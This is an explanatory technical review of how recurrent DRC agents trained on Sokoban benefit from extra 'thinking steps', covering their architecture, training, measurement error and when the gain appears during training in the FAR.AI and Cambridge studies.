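# How the benefit of extra thinking steps changes over training in recurrent Sokoban agents

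## What are these agents, and what does it mean to give them extra thinking steps?

Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agents are neural networks that learn to play the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error. Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced them in 2019 and reported that trained agents solved more puzzles when experimenters held them still for a few moves at the start than when they moved immediately. The board doesn't change during the wait, but the network processes the same picture again at each step and updates its internal memory.

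Two groups have since trained DRC agents, saved copies of the network during training and measured how much each copy benefits from extra thinking steps. One group works at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, and most of the other is at the University of Cambridge. The 2019 work left open how this benefit changes during training and whether it is just a side effect of the agent getting better at the game. Between them, the two groups have data on both questions.

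### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target square. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The game is hard because the player cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner can never leave it, so the level is lost unless that corner is a target, though the player can keep moving until time runs out. A box against a wall can only slide along it. Pushing a box onto the nearest target can also block the only corridor through which another box must pass.

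The harm from such a push may appear only many moves later. The median solution in the training levels is 30 moves long, according to FAR.AI's *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024). A player who always takes the move that looks best right now will lose levels that a player who checks the consequences first would win, so AI researchers use Sokoban to test planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), from the Cambridge group, describes the game as PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer with a limited (polynomial) amount of memory can solve. Nobody knows a fast method that works on boards of every size, but ordinary search still works on the small boards used here. Taufeeque and colleagues ran A*, a standard search algorithm,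 on their levels, and it took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor.

The levels come from a public collection, *boxoban levels* (2018), by Guez, Mirza and colleagues. A program generated them at random. Each level is a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, which leaves 8 by 8 squares to play in. The collection has unfiltered, medium and hard sets.

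In an appendix to *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) describe how they made the harder level sets. The unfiltered set is the generator's raw output, with 900,000 levels for training plus a held-out part. To make the medium set, they trained a small DRC network with one layer and one pass per move, and wiped its memory at every move. It solved around 95% of the easy levels. They then generated new levels and kept only those that this network failed to solve in ten attempts, which gave 450,000 medium levels for training and 50,000 for testing. For the hard set, they trained a larger DRC on a mix of easy and medium levels until it solved around 85%, ran it on a separate batch of medium levels, and kept the first 3,332 that it failed to solve in ten attempts.

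"Medium" and "hard" therefore mean difficult for a DRC network at some stage of its training. They do not directly measure solution length or difficulty for a person. The unfiltered set also contains the occasional very hard level. The selection procedure suggests that the medium set favours finding a benefit from waiting, though Guez and colleagues do not discuss this. The network that selected the medium levels had no memory between moves and did very little computation per move, so one would expect more computation to help on the levels it failed. A benefit is harder to detect on the unfiltered set, because an agent that already solves 99% of it can gain at most one percentage point.

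### What happens in one move

In the name DRC(D, N), D is the number of recurrent layers stacked on top of each other, and N is the number of ticks, or runs through the whole stack, before each move. Nearly all the evidence concerns the DRC(3,3), which has three layers and three ticks.

A move begins with the picture of the board. A small convolutional encoder turns it into a grid of numbers, x, in the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The grid then goes to the three recurrent layers. Each of these is a ConvLSTM, a variant of the long short-term memory unit (LSTM) that engineers have long used for sequences. An LSTM keeps a memory, the cell state c, and passes on an output h. At every update it computes three "gates" that control how much of the old memory survives (F), how much new content u enters (I), and how much of the result the unit passes on (O):

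c′ = F ⊙ c + I ⊙ u

h′ = O ⊙ tanh(c′)

Here ⊙ means multiplication number by number. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is a grid with one cell per square of the board, and the gates at each square depend only on the 3 by 3 patch around it. This makes it natural for the network to store facts about a square in that square's cell.

Within a tick, each layer receives the encoded board, its own memory from the previous tick, and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. Each layer has its own weights, which stay the same across ticks. With three layers and three ticks, the network performs nine sequential layers of computation per move, according to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of FAR.AI's network.

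With 3-by-3 filters, information crosses the board only one square per layer. To speed this up, Guez and colleagues added pool-and-inject, which takes the average and maximum of each layer's output over the whole board, mixes them linearly, and feeds the result to every square at the next tick. Without it, the agent learned markedly more slowly at first but reached the same final performance.

After the third tick, the network flattens the top layer's output into a list of numbers and sends it through an ordinary layer of 256 units. Two small output layers, called heads, follow. The policy head gives a probability for each possible move. The value head estimates the reward still to come in the episode and is used only for training.

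The network is tiny by current standards. FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) has 1.29 million parameters. Guez and colleagues published a count of about 2.04 million for theirs, but they told FAR.AI privately that the two networks are similar in size and that some of the published counts were typos.

### Why a repeated picture adds computation

Call the contents of all the layers' memories and outputs together the hidden state, s, and write T for one tick. In a DRC(3,3) the hidden state after the first move's computation is

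s₁ = T(T(T(s₀, x₁), x₁), x₁)

and the next move starts from s₁. The network does not wipe the hidden state between moves, so whatever it worked out about the level at move one is still available at move two.

Suppose the experimenter shows the first picture again and ignores the network's proposed move. The encoded board x₁ is the same, so the network gets no new information about the level, but it runs three more ticks, starting from s₁ instead of s₀. Five repeats add 15 ticks, so the network chooses its first real move after 18 ticks instead of the usual three.

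A feed-forward network cannot benefit from extra thinking steps. Its output depends only on the current picture, so it must do any looking ahead in a single pass, and showing it the same picture again gives the same move probabilities. Guez and colleagues and the FAR.AI group each trained a ResNet, a deep convolutional network without memory, for comparison. In the 2019 experiments, the ResNet still solved 96% of unfiltered test levels after a billion training steps, against 99% for the DRC(3,3). FAR.AI's ResNet has 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as the group's DRC(3,3).

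A DRC thus repeats its computation in two ways. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) uses "depth-recurrence" for repeated passes on the same observation within a move, and "temporal recurrence" for the memory that connects one move to the next. In that paper's Sokoban experiments, models with temporal recurrence did better at every compute budget. Waiting relies on temporal recurrence, so an agent with one tick per move can also benefit from waiting. Bush and colleagues confirmed this for a DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and no repeated ticks.

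### How the agents learn

The agents are trained with model-free reinforcement learning. An agent plays Sokoban and collects rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights after each short stretch of play. The network doesn't receive the rules of Sokoban in a form it could use to simulate moves, and the training procedure contains no search algorithm. Systems such as AlphaZero, by contrast, are given the rules and use them to look ahead through a tree of positions.

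In FAR.AI's version, the agent loses 0.1 for every step it takes, gains 1 when it pushes a box onto a target, loses 1 when it pushes one off, and gains 10 when all four boxes are in place. A 30-move solution without detours is then worth 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points, ignoring the discount on later rewards. Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues give the penalty per step as 0.01. An agent that takes extra steps to gain time before a dangerous push therefore loses ten times as much reward per step under FAR.AI's version.

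The update rule is a form of actor-critic learning called IMPALA. If g is the return that followed a move and v the return that the value head had predicted, the algorithm changes the policy's weights in the direction

(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the chosen move a. Moves that turned out better than predicted become more likely, and the others less likely. The remaining terms in the training objective make the value prediction more accurate, keep the policy from becoming too certain too early, and hold the weights and outputs small. None of them mentions plans or rewards the network for considering alternatives.

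The training algorithm does, however, pass error signals back through the hidden state to earlier moves, over stretches of 20 consecutive moves in both Guez and colleagues' and Bush and colleagues' set-ups. If storing a half-finished calculation at one move leads to a better push ten moves later, the update can strengthen the weights that stored it. A network could therefore learn to spread its calculations over several moves without being explicitly trained to, but whether it does is an empirical question.

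### Thinking steps and the thinking gain

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at some point in training. Experimenters can test it as a complete agent with the skill the network had at that point.

A thinking step, as the literature calls it, is a step at the start of an episode in which the network receives the first observation again and updates its hidden state while the player stays in place. The experimenter keeps the player still by discarding the agent's chosen move or replacing it with a "no-op", an action with no effect. The weights do not change during thinking steps, and the agent is not trained with them.

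The thinking gain of a checkpoint is the percentage of a fixed set of levels that it solves with k thinking steps, minus the percentage it solves with none:

gain(k) = solve rate(k) − solve rate(0)

If a hypothetical checkpoint solves 60% of the levels without extra thinking steps and 64% with five, its gain is four percentage points. The gain can be negative, since waiting may worsen the performance of an agent that usually moves straight away.

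The FAR.AI group calls the benefit of extra thinking steps the "planning effect" and compares eight thinking steps with none. Bush and colleagues use five, and in an appendix they describe their measure as the number of levels that the agent cannot solve by default but can solve after waiting. Taken literally, that count ignores levels that the agent solves by default but fails after waiting, so it can't be negative and is larger than the net gain whenever such levels exist.

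### The 2019 finding

Guez and colleagues tested networks that had finished training on unfiltered Sokoban levels. They forced the agents to take up to ten no-ops at the start of each episode, then let them play normally. Five networks each played the same 5,000 medium levels. The DRC networks improved by "about 5%". A standard LSTM, whose memory is a flat list of numbers without the layout of the board, showed no such improvement.

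Taufeeque and colleagues write that, as Guez and colleagues had shown, six thinking steps raise the success rate by 4.7%, with a slight drop beyond 16 steps. None of these figures appears in the text of the 2019 paper by Guez and colleagues, which tested at most ten steps. The sentence refers to a plot of FAR.AI's own agent, so the 4.7% is most likely FAR.AI's measurement, and the credit to Guez and colleagues is for the general effect. The 4.7% is consistent with the "about 5%" that Guez and colleagues report, though they do not say whether they mean percentage points, which is the natural reading.

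Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects on behaviour. Many other definitions require a planner to simulate possible futures with a model of its environment, which excludes a DRC because it has no explicit model. They proposed that a planner should cope with new situations from a vast space of possible ones, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think. The third test is the most distinctive. A chess program that searches through positions plays better with ten seconds per move than with one because it searches further, while a table of memorised responses gives the same answer however long one waits. Extra time should matter most where mistakes can't be undone, as in Sokoban. Because the DRC improved after no-ops, they concluded that it had learned a strategy that it computes and refines "through a series of identical steps".

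The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because search is not the only process that improves with repetition. A recurrent network might need a few passes before its memory holds a usable description of a new board. Waiting would then improve its first moves even if it never compared two courses of action. Bush and colleagues note that mechanisms other than planning could produce this kind of behaviour, and both later groups examined the networks' internal states for that reason. The comparison with the plain LSTM does show that having a memory is not enough to produce the gain. But the plain LSTMs were also much worse at the game. The larger one that Guez and colleagues report, with three layers and three ticks, solved 74% of unfiltered levels after a billion steps, while the DRC(3,3) solved 99%. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the gain depends on the architecture or on the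 level of skill.

Unlike Guez and colleagues, the two later groups tested a single network at many stages of its training, which held the architecture fixed while the network's skill changed.

### The two training runs

Both groups trained a DRC(3,3) with 32 channels on the 900,000 unfiltered training levels, following the 2019 recipe closely but with some differences.

| | Taufeeque and colleagues (FAR.AI) | Bush and colleagues |
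|---|---|---|
| Input | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square, outer wall included | 8×8×7 array that marks which of seven states each square is in, no outer wall |
| Moves available | Up, down, left, right | Up, down, left, right, stay |
| Cost per step | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Training length | 2.003 billion environment steps | 250 million environment steps |
| Unfiltered test levels solved at the end | 99.3% | 97.3% |
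| Levels for the thinking tests | Medium validation set (50,000) and hard set | 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard for the finished agent; 1,000 medium for checkpoints |
| Thinking steps | Several numbers; the planning effect compares 8 with 0 | 0 to 5 for the finished agent; 5 for checkpoints |
| Training period covered | The whole run | Every million steps over the first 50 million |

The differences in the last row limit the comparison. Bush and colleagues' checkpoints are closely spaced but cover a fifth of their run, or a fortieth of FAR.AI's (calculated). They can show a good deal about how the gain first appears, but of the two, only FAR.AI's curve helps show what happens to it later.

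The agents also differ in how they can get extra thinking time on their own. Bush and colleagues' agent can choose to stay put, with a penalty of 0.01. FAR.AI's agent cannot, so to delay a push it has to walk around, with a penalty of 0.1 per move. Learning under these different conditions could well affect how much each agent still gains when an experimenter gives it extra thinking steps without a penalty.

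## How large is the gain in a fully trained agent, and how precisely can it be measured?

The most precise measurement of the thinking gain comes from FAR.AI's finished network, because it was tested on the most levels. Taufeeque and colleagues ran it on the 50,000 medium validation levels with different numbers of thinking steps, from 0 to 16. It solved 76.6% of the levels with none and 81.3%, its best result, with six. The gain is therefore 4.7 percentage points, or roughly 2,300 levels.

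This effect is large compared with the gain from the second half of training. The same network solved 70.4% of the medium levels after one billion training steps and 76.6% after two billion, a gain of 6.2 points (calculated). Standing still for six steps adds about three quarters as much by giving the network 18 more ticks before its first move, without changing the weights.

### More waiting helps only up to a point

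The solve rate eventually stops rising as the agent waits longer, but versions of the FAR.AI paper differ on when it starts to fall. In one version it peaks at six steps, while in another Taufeeque and colleagues mention a slight drop only beyond 16 steps. Both descriptions fit a curve that rises quickly and then stays almost flat for a while. In either case, the group's eight-step "planning effect" measures the gain close to its maximum.

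At least two things could explain why longer waits stop helping. The hidden state may settle, so that further passes over the same picture change little. The network may also handle ten identical pictures in a row badly because it has rarely processed such sequences. FAR.AI's agent has no action for staying put, so in training it sees the same picture twice in a row only when it walks into a wall or tries a push that cannot succeed.

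Taufeeque and colleagues saw a similar pattern on levels unlike those in training. They replaced the network's final layers, which accept only a 10-by-10 board, with small linear classifiers that read the next move from the recurrent layers, so the network could play on larger boards. They tested it on a collection of Sokoban levels by many designers, doubling the number of thinking steps from 2 up to 128. Two to four steps helped a little on most sets of levels, and more steps gave no further gain.

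Individual levels differed a great deal, however. The network solved one level of 13 by 17 squares only after 128 thinking steps. It solved another with anything from 0 to 16 steps and failed it with 32 or more. On zig-zag levels, where the agent must take boxes through winding lanes, it succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on larger ones no matter how long it waited. The peak at six steps on the medium levels is therefore an average over levels where the agent would still benefit from more steps and levels where it has already taken too many.

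### Levels gained and levels lost

The gain of 4.7 points is a net figure. The network solved 6.87% of the medium levels only with six thinking steps and 2.23% only without them. The remaining entries in the table below come from subtraction, using these shares and the two solve rates.

| | Solved after six thinking steps | Failed after six thinking steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with no thinking steps | 74.4% | 2.23% | 76.6% |
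| Failed with no thinking steps | 6.87% | 16.5% | 23.4% |
| Total | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

The difference between the two published shares is 4.64 points, and the figure of 4.7 comes from subtracting rounded solve rates. Waiting changed the outcome on 9.1% of the levels. About three levels went from unsolved to solved for every one that went from solved to unsolved.

Six extra passes change the agent's hidden state, and even a small change can switch its move when it rates two moves about equally. Some levels would therefore flip from failure to success, and others from success to failure, even if the extra computation had no value. But such a disturbance gives no reason to expect three levels gained for every one lost. That imbalance is the evidence that the extra computation improves the agent's choices, though the 2.23% of levels lost show that it doesn't improve all of them.

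The solve rate also does not reflect changes on the 74.4% of levels that the agent solves with or without thinking steps. After thinking, it finishes some of these levels sooner and others later. Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate the effects with three medium levels, each played with no thinking steps and with six.

In one of them, the agent solves the level only when it thinks first. When it moves immediately, it starts by pushing box C one square to the right. It then pushes box A onto its target, but can no longer get box B onto the target that B needs. After six thinking steps, it pushes A onto its target first and solves the level. The push of C caused the failure, but it became a problem only when the agent came to move a different box.

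In another level, the agent reaches the same solution with and without thinking steps. Without them, it walks back and forth several times before touching a box, whereas with them it goes straight to the first box. The agent seems to walk back and forth to get more time to think, which the thinking steps make unnecessary. Since it loses 0.1 points for every step it takes in the level, it earns a higher return after thinking, but both attempts count equally in the solve rate.

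Thinking makes the agent slower in the remaining example. Without thinking, it moves C partway, puts A and B on their targets, and deals with C and D on the way back. After thinking, it still solves the level, but it starts with B and then has to walk back across the board to reach A.

Changes in speed therefore have effects in both directions, and the thinking gain as defined here ignores them. Measuring the gain in average return instead would count both saved steps and additional levels solved. But return depends on the step penalty, which differs tenfold between the two runs, so their gains in return would be hard to compare.

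### What the agent does differently after thinking

Taufeeque and colleagues also measured when the agent placed each of the four boxes on a target, and separately examined the levels it solved with six thinking steps but not without them. On these levels, the agent that moved immediately placed its first box about four steps too early, and much earlier than it did on an average level. After six thinking steps, it no longer made this mistake. They conclude that extra time makes the agent less short-sighted, because it delays placing the first box to keep the level solvable.

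Placing a box on a target earns one point immediately, and finishing the level earns ten. FAR.AI's training discounts later rewards by 3% per step, so ten points that arrive 30 steps later are still worth about four points now (calculated). An agent that places its first box four steps earlier but loses the level as a result is therefore acting against its training objective. The early placement looks like an error from too little computation rather than a preference for quick rewards.

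The researchers selected the rescued levels by outcome, so every attempt without thinking in this group failed and every attempt with six thinking steps succeeded. Early first boxes are common among these failures, but the timing data cannot show how many of the failures they caused. An agent with a poor plan for the whole level might place the first box early and also go wrong later.

Taufeeque and colleagues think that avoiding an early blunder is only part of the explanation. Even without thinking steps, the agent takes more than six steps on average to get its first box onto a target. Since it can compute during those steps, they infer that the six extra steps help it form a more complete solution. The inference is weaker than it looks, because the agent can ruin a level long before any box reaches a target. In the rescued example above, the harmful push moved a box by one square at the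 start. We also can't infer much from the average about the particular levels where the agent acts too soon.

Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by the smallest number of thinking steps at which the network solved them, and used A* to find the length of each level's shortest solution. Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions on average. This is what one would expect if the network uses the extra steps to build its plan piece by piece, since a longer plan would take more passes to complete.

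This grouping also calls for caution because extra thinking steps make the agent fail some levels it would otherwise solve. For example, it may fail a level after six steps that it first solved after four. Testing many numbers of steps gives each level several chances to succeed, so levels on which the agent is unreliable will tend to be grouped as needing more thinking, whatever the cause of the unreliability. Long levels may be overrepresented among these because they offer more opportunities for error.

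Evidence from inside the Cambridge group's agent also supports this. Bush and colleagues used small linear classifiers to read the agent's planned moves and pushes from its memory while it waited for five steps, or 15 extra ticks. During the wait, the decoded plans increasingly matched the agent's later actions, an improvement that Bush and colleagues attribute to deeper search.

The relation between solution length and thinking time does not hold for every DRC. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated their analysis on a DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick per move. Its gain was similar to the DRC(3,3)'s, and it also took longer to place its first three boxes after thinking, but it placed the fourth earlier and so finished the levels sooner. However, the levels it solved only after more thinking steps did not have longer solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the small network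 has limited capacity for planning, so extra passes help it avoid hasty moves but do not extend its plans to harder levels.

The number of positions A* has to examine was a poor predictor of thinking time. If the network searched like A*, levels where A* examines more positions should also need more thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues write in the main text that the two quantities do not correlate, though the plot's caption mentions a weak correlation towards the end. They conclude that the network works differently from A*. The result is one of their reasons for doubting, with low confidence, that the network generates several complete or partial plans and picks the best.

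That conclusion is weakly supported. The number of positions A* examines depends on the rule of thumb that guides it, here the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target. This rule ignores walls and other boxes, so A* wastes a lot of work on levels where the nearest target is the wrong one. Different levels would be hard for a search with a better rule, and the paper acknowledges that the network may be using a different one. The weak relation to A* rules out that the network closely copies A*, but not that it searches in some other way.

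### The replication by Bush and colleagues

Bush and colleagues tested their own fully trained DRC(3,3) on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels, with zero to five thinking steps. The agent solved more levels of both kinds when given thinking steps. They plot the solve rates but list no numbers for this agent, so the gain can be compared only roughly with FAR.AI's 4.7 points. But the effect appeared in a second network with a different input format, a step penalty ten times smaller and an eighth of the training, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of FAR.AI's set-up.

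They do give numbers for two DRCs of other shapes, which they trained for 100 million steps. A DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick, solved 94.2% of unseen levels, and five thinking steps let it solve an additional 5.3% of medium levels. A DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine ticks, solved 84.9% of unseen levels, and five thinking steps let it solve an additional 0.8% of medium levels. Both networks run nine layers of computation per move, so five thinking steps give each of them 45 more, but the DRC(9,1) gained much more from them.

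Bush and colleagues treat both results as behavioural evidence of planning. For the DRC(1,9), a gain of 0.8 percentage points would be only eight levels in a test of 1,000, and whether that difference is meaningful depends on the measurement error.

### How large the measurement error is

Once trained, the Cambridge group's agent always picks the move it rates highest, so repeating the test on the same levels gives the same result. The uncertainty comes from the choice of levels, because another sample of medium levels would contain a different number that the agent solves only with extra thinking steps or only without them.

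One can work out this error from the shares of levels gained and lost. Write b for the share that the agent solves only after thinking and c for the share that it solves only without thinking. For each level, let d be the change in outcome, which is +1 for a gained level, −1 for a lost one and 0 for all others. The average of d is the thinking gain:

gain = b − c

The square of d is 1 for every level that changes in either direction, so its average is b + c. The variance of d is the average square minus the square of the average. For n levels drawn at random, the variance of the measured gain is this quantity divided by n:

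variance of the gain = (b + c − (b − c)²) / n

FAR.AI's figures are b = 0.0687 and c = 0.0223. The numerator is 0.0910 − 0.0022 = 0.0888, and its square root is 0.298. Dividing that by the square root of n gives the standard error, the typical distance between a measured gain and the true one. The standard error is 0.13 percentage points for 50,000 levels and 0.94 for 1,000 levels. These error figures and the ones below were calculated for this reference.

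FAR.AI's gain of 4.64 points is thus about 35 times its standard error, so chance in the choice of levels cannot explain it. The 95% interval runs from about 4.4 to 4.9. With only 1,000 levels, the same gain would have an interval from about 2.8 to 6.5, which is enough to show that waiting helps but too wide to give the size of the benefit precisely.

The calculation relies on the agent playing the same levels with and without thinking steps. With separate samples of levels, differences in difficulty between the samples would have added noise, and the standard error for 1,000 levels would have been 1.8 points instead of 0.94. Reusing the levels therefore gives the same precision as testing almost four times as many in separate samples.

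If the test used 1,000 levels and about as many changed outcome as in FAR.AI's network, the DRC(1,9)'s gain of 0.8 points is less than one standard error from zero, so it does not by itself show that this network benefits from waiting. On the same assumptions, the DRC(9,1)'s gain of 5.3 points is more than five standard errors from zero, and the difference between the two gains is too large to attribute to chance.

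It also matters whether Bush and colleagues counted only the levels gained in their checkpoint tests or subtracted the levels lost. FAR.AI's network would score 69 per 1,000 if only gains were counted and 46 if losses were subtracted.

Picking the best result across several numbers of thinking steps causes a related bias. For the larger levels, Taufeeque and colleagues list the highest solve rate at any number of thinking steps next to the solve rate without thinking. The highest rate can never be lower than the rate without thinking, and on small sets one level solved by chance can raise it. On the Microban set of 155 levels, one version of their table shows an increase from 31.0% to 31.6% at 64 steps, which is one additional level. For the DRC(1,1), they also defined the planning effect as the best result minus the result without thinking. The bias is small with 50,000 levels, but it would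 noticeably inflate small gains measured on 1,000.

### What this means for comparing checkpoints

A change in the thinking gain between two checkpoints is the difference between two measured gains, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single gain. The table shows how far apart two gains must be before the difference exceeds what chance would produce in 95% of cases, assuming that the shares gained and lost are the same as in FAR.AI's final network.

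| Levels tested at each checkpoint | Standard error of one gain | Smallest difference between two checkpoints that stands out from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.94 points | 2.6 points |
| 3,332 (the whole hard set) | 0.52 points | 1.4 points |
| 50,000 (the whole medium validation set) | 0.13 points | 0.4 points |

Bush and colleagues used 1,000 medium levels for each checkpoint, so two neighbouring points on their curve could differ by a point or two without any change in the network's ability to use extra time. To detect a difference of one point between two checkpoints, they would have needed about 6,800 levels for each. Their data can show a trend over many checkpoints, since averaging ten neighbouring checkpoints would reduce the standard error from 0.94 to about 0.3 if the errors were independent. The errors would not be fully independent if every checkpoint played the same 1,000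 levels, because an unusual sample would shift the whole curve up or down. That shared error would partly cancel in a comparison of two points on the curve.

The figures in the table also change with the stage of training, because the error depends on how many levels change outcome, and a young network may change fewer. If waiting rescues 2% of the levels at some early checkpoint and loses 1%, the standard error with 1,000 levels is 0.55 points. That is smaller than before, but the gain is only one point, so it is still hard to tell from zero. It is therefore difficult to locate exactly when a small gain first appears with a test of this size.

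FAR.AI's larger test sets make sampling error a minor concern for the medium levels. The hard set is 15 times smaller, so its curve is about four times as noisy under the same assumptions. The results cover all 3,332 levels in the hard set, so this error matters only for conclusions about hard levels in general. In an appendix, Taufeeque and colleagues plotted learning curves from random samples of 1,024 levels. Gains computed from samples of that size would be about as uncertain as the Cambridge group's.

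These calculations don't account for differences between training runs. The standard error of 0.13 points applies to the one network FAR.AI measured, and a second network of the same design with a different random start might have a gain of three points or six. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five networks of each type and picked one DRC(3,3) for the main analysis. They report that their training was much less stable than that of Guez and colleagues, with wide differences between the five networks and large oscillations over time. A network's solve rate can therefore swing between checkpoints without any lasting change in how it uses extra computation. A test on 50,000 levels will reliably detect such a swing, but only further training runs can show whether it would happen again.

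The number of thinking steps also adds uncertainty. Six steps were best for FAR.AI's finished network, but a network earlier in training might need more or fewer. A test with a fixed number of steps, such as the five that the Cambridge group used for its checkpoints, could therefore show a falling gain when only the best number of steps has changed. FAR.AI tested its checkpoints with several numbers of steps, so its results can be used to check for such a shift, although the planning effect uses only the results for zero and eight steps.

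## At what point in training do extra steps start to help?

Extra thinking steps start to help early in training. In FAR.AI's run of 2 billion environment steps, they gave the agent a strong benefit by 70 million steps, about 3.5% of the way through. In the Cambridge group's shorter run, the benefit appeared within the first 50 million steps. Neither group reports exactly when it began, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as the beginning.

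### FAR.AI's curve

In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) tracked the thinking gain over training by testing copies of the DRC(3,3) from different stages of the run on the medium validation levels. This is another version of the FAR.AI paper discussed above, with the same solve rates for the finished network. They plotted solve rate against training steps, with separate curves for 0, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 thinking steps and one for the memoryless ResNet. They then subtracted the zero-step curve from the eight-step curve.

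The resulting gain rose rapidly and was strong by 70 million training steps. It then shrank slowly on medium levels but kept growing on hard ones. The gain on medium levels must therefore have been larger early in training than at the end, when eight thinking steps added no more than the 4.7 points that six added. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also write in *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary for general readers, that the agent benefited greatly from extra thinking time early in training.

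The network was still far from its final skill at that stage. At 100 million steps, the earliest point for which Garriga-Alonso and colleagues give solve rates, it solved 47.9% of the medium levels without extra thinking steps, compared with 76.6% at the end of the run.

A strong gain had appeared by 70 million steps of training, but it may have appeared earlier. The paper does not state how often the group saved the network early in the run, and the spacing limits how precisely the rise can be dated. If the group had tested copies 20 million steps apart, a jump between 50 and 70 million would look the same as a steady climb over that interval. The paper also mentions no early checkpoint with a zero or negative gain. The gain must have been close to zero at the start, because an untrained network solves almost no medium levels with or without waiting, but the paper does not show how long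 it stayed there.

### The smaller network

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI repeated the test on the small DRC(1,1), plotting its solve rate on medium levels over training, and report a thinking gain similar to that of the DRC(3,3). The early rise therefore doesn't require three layers or repeated ticks within a move. A memory that lasts from one move to the next seems to be enough, at least in a convolutional network of this kind. Eight thinking steps also give the small network much less extra computation, with eight passes through one layer compared with 24 passes through three layers for the DRC(3,3).

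However, the two curves use different measures. The DRC(1,1) curve shows the best result at any tested number of thinking steps, which biases the gain upward and makes it appear earlier. This measure also hides early harm, because it turns negative only if every tested number of steps makes the agent worse. A network early in training that did better with two thinking steps and much worse with sixteen would still show a gain.

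This network may also not be typical. FAR.AI's learning curves for the DRC(3,3) and the ResNet matched those of Guez and colleagues, but the curve for the DRC(1,1) did not, and Garriga-Alonso and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. A DRC(1,1) trained with the 2019 code might have benefited from extra steps at a different point in training.

### The Cambridge group's closely spaced checkpoints

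Bush and colleagues studied the early phase in more detail, saving their DRC(3,3) every million environment steps for the first 50 million. They tested each copy on 1,000 medium levels, with the agent either moving at once or standing still for the first five steps, and recorded how many more levels it solved after waiting.

The checkpoints are closely spaced compared with FAR.AI's figure of 70 million steps, but the network changes a lot from one to the next. The group trained with a batch size of 16 on stretches of 20 moves. If a batch consists of 16 such stretches, the algorithm updates the weights once every 320 environment steps, or about 3,100 times between checkpoints (calculated).

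The paper does not give the training step at which extra thinking steps start to help. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether this gain appears together with the agent's internal plans, so they plotted the number of extra levels solved against the scores of the probes that read those plans. Each point is one checkpoint, but neither axis shows training time, so the plots show which checkpoints gain more from extra steps but not which came first.

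The paper describes the timing in words. The agent begins to benefit reliably from extra time only once its plan representations are sufficiently formed, and these largely emerge early in the 50-million-step window. According to Appendix C.4, the gain begins at around the stage of training when the agent becomes able to improve its plans while it waits. The gain must therefore have appeared well before the end of the window, and at least some earlier checkpoints must have shown no reliable gain. The word "reliably" also suggests that a few early checkpoints may have solved extra levels without a consistent pattern.

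These descriptions don't establish whether the gain rose smoothly or abruptly. The group reports a strong correlation between the gain and the probe scores, but the correlation could be equally strong whether both jumped at 10 million steps or both climbed steadily for 40 million. A plot of the gain against training steps would show which happened, and the group must already have the data for it, since every point in the existing plot comes from a known checkpoint.

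It is also unclear whether the group counted only the levels that the agent solves because of waiting, or also subtracted those it fails because of waiting. Without that subtraction, the curve starts when waiting begins to change outcomes, which may be before it produces a net improvement.

Randomness in the agent's moves could add to this. During training, the agent samples each move from the policy's probabilities, whereas the finished agent always takes the move it rates highest. If the group tested its checkpoints with sampled moves, some levels would count as newly solved only because the second attempt was luckier. A network with a 10% chance of solving each medium level would, on average, fail on the first attempt and succeed on the second for 9% of them, even if waiting had no effect (calculated).

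### Comparing the two runs

One run is eight times as long as the other, so a point in one can correspond to several points in the other, depending on how you measure progress through training. The table shows when the Cambridge agent would reach the point at which FAR.AI's gain was strong, under each measure. The conversions are original to this report.

| Measure of progress | FAR.AI's run when the gain was strong | Same point in the Cambridge run |
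|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | 70 million | 70 million steps, 20 million after the last of the 50 checkpoints |
| Share of the planned run | 3.5% | About 9 million steps |
| Weight updates | About 13,700 | About 4.4 million steps |

The last row relies on the FAR.AI paper's description of its training loop. The algorithm takes one gradient step after collecting 20 moves from each of 256 parallel games, or 5,120 environment steps in total.

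The share of the run is probably the least useful of these measures. The planned length of a run affects training mainly through the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Both groups start the rate at 0.0004 and lower it linearly, FAR.AI to a hundredth of that value and the Cambridge group to zero. After 9 million steps, it has fallen by less than 4% in the Cambridge run and by less than 1% in FAR.AI's. Because the two learning rates are almost the same early in training, there is little reason for the gain to appear eight times sooner in the Cambridge run just because it was planned to be shorter.

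Environment steps seem a better common measure than weight updates. The Cambridge agent solved 97.3% of unfiltered test levels after 250 million steps, between the FAR.AI agent's 95.4% at 100 million and 97.9% at 500 million. The two networks thus needed roughly similar amounts of play to reach similar skill, although the Cambridge network had received about 16 times as many updates per environment step. The comparison slightly favours the Cambridge agent because its learning rate had already fallen to zero, which usually improves final performance.

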